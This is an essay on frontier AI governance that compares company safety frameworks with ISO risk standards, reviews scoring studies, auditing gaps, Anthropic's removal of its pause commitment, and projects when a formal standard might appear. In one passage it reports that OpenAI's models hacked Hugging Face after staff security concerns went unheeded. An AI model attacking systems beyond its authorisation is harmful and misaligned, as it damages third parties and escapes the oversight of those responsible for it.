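ISO/IEC 42001, the general standard on managing AI, appeared 13 months after ChatGPT. Anyone who counts it should also count ISO 26262, which applied to the electronics in cars but wasn't written for machine learning. ISO published that standard in 2011, so the automotive lag would be about minus four years. The lag for frontier AI is therefore no shorter than the lag for cars, whether or not we count these more general standards.

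### What frameworks and risk standards can take from each other

A company framework might function as a standard even if it isn't called one. Ziosi and colleagues examined this by comparing the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with risk standards at each stage of risk management.

| Stage | Stronger in company frameworks | Stronger in risk standards |
|---|---|---|
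| Organising the work | Outside testing, and channels for reporting incidents | Clear responsibility at the top, separate oversight, enough staff and money |
| Setting limits | Capability thresholds for particular dangers | Reasons for each limit, and a link to how likely and how severe the harm is |
| Finding risks | Specific catastrophic risks to look for | A systematic search, including what the company doesn't know |
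| Analysing risks | Tests of the model, with early signs that trigger deeper tests | Several methods, combined into an estimate of the risk |
| Deciding what to do | Set outcomes, such as "do not release" | Decisions both before and after safeguards, with a record of the reasoning |
| Reducing risks | Filters against misuse, and release in stages | A justified plan, and a check on the risk that remains |

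Company frameworks differ most from established safety standards in how they set limits on risk. In aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Most AI companies instead describe a situation they want to avoid, such as a model giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. They rarely explain why they chose that threshold or how a test score translates into a probability of harm. When a framework has several levels, it is unclear whether a given level represents the same risk for cyberattacks as for biology.

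The frameworks also tend to begin with a list of dangers, while under ISO 31000 an organisation should look for risks of every kind. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the work manageable, but they might exclude a serious danger that nobody can measure yet.

The standards also have weaknesses. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, and risk standards rarely call for outside testing. They are abstract because they were meant to suit almost any organisation, and ISO does not review them often enough to keep up with frontier AI.

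Ziosi and colleagues conclude that future standards should combine ISO standards and company frameworks. A committee could then take its structure from ISO and much of its content from the companies, which is a reason to expect drafting to take less time than it did for ISO/PAS 8800. But neither source can provide a reliable way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a test result, and combining them won't produce one.

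Ziosi and colleagues compared only published texts. A company may justify its thresholds carefully in private, or ignore its framework altogether. They also chose the most established frameworks, so newer or smaller developers may do worse.

### How the published frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored all 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion and supported all 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

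Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A committee could therefore write a standard much stronger than the typical framework using only commitments that at least one developer had already made.

The room for improvement differed by subject. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks those decisions, the median score was 20% and the best practices combined would score 75%. On analysing and evaluating risks, the figures were 17% and 39%. Companies can borrow governance from older industries, but they may have to invent ways of analysing frontier risks. This fits the earlier suggestion that a committee could write process requirements fairly quickly but would need much longer to write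 tests.

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

The criteria behind these percentages come from a SaferAI risk-management proposal, and three of its authors also worked on the evaluation, so a different group might have weighted the criteria differently. SaferAI staff also contributed to the Oxford-led comparison, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not how well they carried it out. They also did not score any formal standard, so it is unknown whether ISO/PAS 8800 would have done much better.

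### Whether a company can fail its own test

People use standards partly to tell whether a company has done what it should. This works only if the text is specific enough that a company could fail to meet it, and if someone outside the company can check whether it has.

Many company frameworks are too vague for an outsider to show that a company has broken them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

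Even a clearly written threshold depends on what the company compares its model with. According to METR, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Stelling and colleagues found that several other companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose five companies release models that are equally helpful to an attacker. All five could cross the threshold under OpenAI's method, but none would if each company counted only what its own model adds to the other four, even though the public would be less safe than in 2021. A standards committee would have to choose one baseline for everyone, and that choice could decide which models a company may sell.

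The EU code is stricter about the form of risk levels. METR quotes a measure that requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Two signatories can still choose different levels.

California has given company frameworks some legal force. Stelling and colleagues report that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since those with fewer firm commitments are harder to violate.

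Outside checks are weaker still in Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the AI Security Institute can't compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over access and the lack of independent verification among ten gaps in the country's approach (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

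The Joint Commitment provides for an external auditor but sets no penalty for a company that doesn't hire one. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball notes a New York Times report, published the same day, that cybersecurity concerns among OpenAI's staff had gone unheeded months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If the report is right, a company's internal checks may fail when it is in a hurry, which is when an outside auditor would be most useful.

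An auditor also needs criteria to audit against. The Joint Commitment's test is whether a company's controls are working, but it doesn't define "working". If the six companies do hire auditors, the auditors will probably want an agreed definition, which would create some demand for a standard.

Formal standards don't fully pass this test either. ISO does not inspect carmakers, and a company can claim to follow ISO/PAS 8800 without proving it. But a customer or a court can compare the company's conduct with a text that the company did not write alone.

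### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A standard also has to last long enough for others to rely on it. The best test so far is a change Anthropic made in February 2026.

Before its third version, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training or hold back a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The commitment did not depend on rivals promising the same, but version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the same version, Anthropic also promises regular public reports on risk.

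Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests had given less clear answers about danger than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

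These reasons are plausible. A pause badly hurts the company that pauses and does little good if its rivals release equally dangerous models a month later. But Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anyone relying on the promise in January 2026 had lost it by March, and nobody outside the company had a vote on the change.

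An ISO committee can also weaken a document, but it has to ballot its members first, which takes months and lets opponents object. Membership of ISO wouldn't have forced Anthropic to pause, since companies are free to stop following a standard. But the standard would still exist, and everyone could see that the company had stopped following it.

Frameworks do need frequent changes of another kind. A list of tests written for GPT-4 would be of little use for GPT-6, and a company that never updated its list would be less safe. Stelling and colleagues complain that companies have weakened some commitments without publishing what they changed and why, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a needed update or a weaker commitment. Anthropic did explain its change, but the framework it replaced was the one that had received the top score in their evaluation two months earlier.

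Anthropic's argument in effect supports common rules. A company that won't pause alone might do so if its competitors had to pause too. A voluntary standard could not guarantee that they would, but a government could make its text compulsory.

### First drafts of a standard, or substitutes for one

The automotive record supports the view that company documents can become standards. ISO based ISO/TR 4804, published in December 2020, on *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper released 17 months earlier. ISO did something similar for medical devices, building on an American and British guide three years later.

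The frontier documents could develop in the same way. Companies introduced safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and within about two years California required large developers to have them. METR found that all 12 frameworks published by December 2025 covered safeguards on release, accountability and future updates, and that nine set capability thresholds. A committee would therefore find that companies agree on the outline, if not on the numbers. Governments are converging as well. In July 2026, institutes from nine countries and the EU finished their first joint guidance on testing AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

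Supporters of the Joint Commitment see it as a beginning. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though with unanswered questions. The commitment's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

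The opposite worry is that voluntary documents make formal ones seem unnecessary. From 2023 to 2026, federal policy on frontier safety went from one set of voluntary promises to another. In 2023, the White House secured promises from companies to test their models, and the companies expected regulation to replace those promises. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order with another voluntary framework. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, interprets the order as a continuation of the 2023 approach. The Joint Commitment came three months after the order.

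The administration seems content with this. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The commitment may last a long time if politicians are comfortable with it.

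Some of the documents can't serve as first drafts for a standards committee because outsiders can't read them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish its voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models, after reviewing it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There may be good security reasons to keep parts of the framework private.

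It is hard to know which effect is stronger, because nobody can observe what companies and governments would have done without the voluntary documents. Having a law seems to matter. In the EU, the code of practice exists because developers needed to know how to meet their duties under the AI Act, and the Act provides for standards to replace the code. In the United States, no federal law requires anyone to replace the Joint Commitment with something firmer.

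If the optimistic view is right, the precedents give a rough idea of the remaining wait. Suppose a recognised body opened a project in January 2027 and began with the existing frameworks and codes. At the speed of ISO/TR 4804, which was a technical report without requirements, it would publish in about June 2028, five and a half years after ChatGPT's release. At the speed of the medical guidance, it would publish in January 2030, just over seven years after the release. Both dates depend on the project starting next month, and no recognised body has announced that it will start one.
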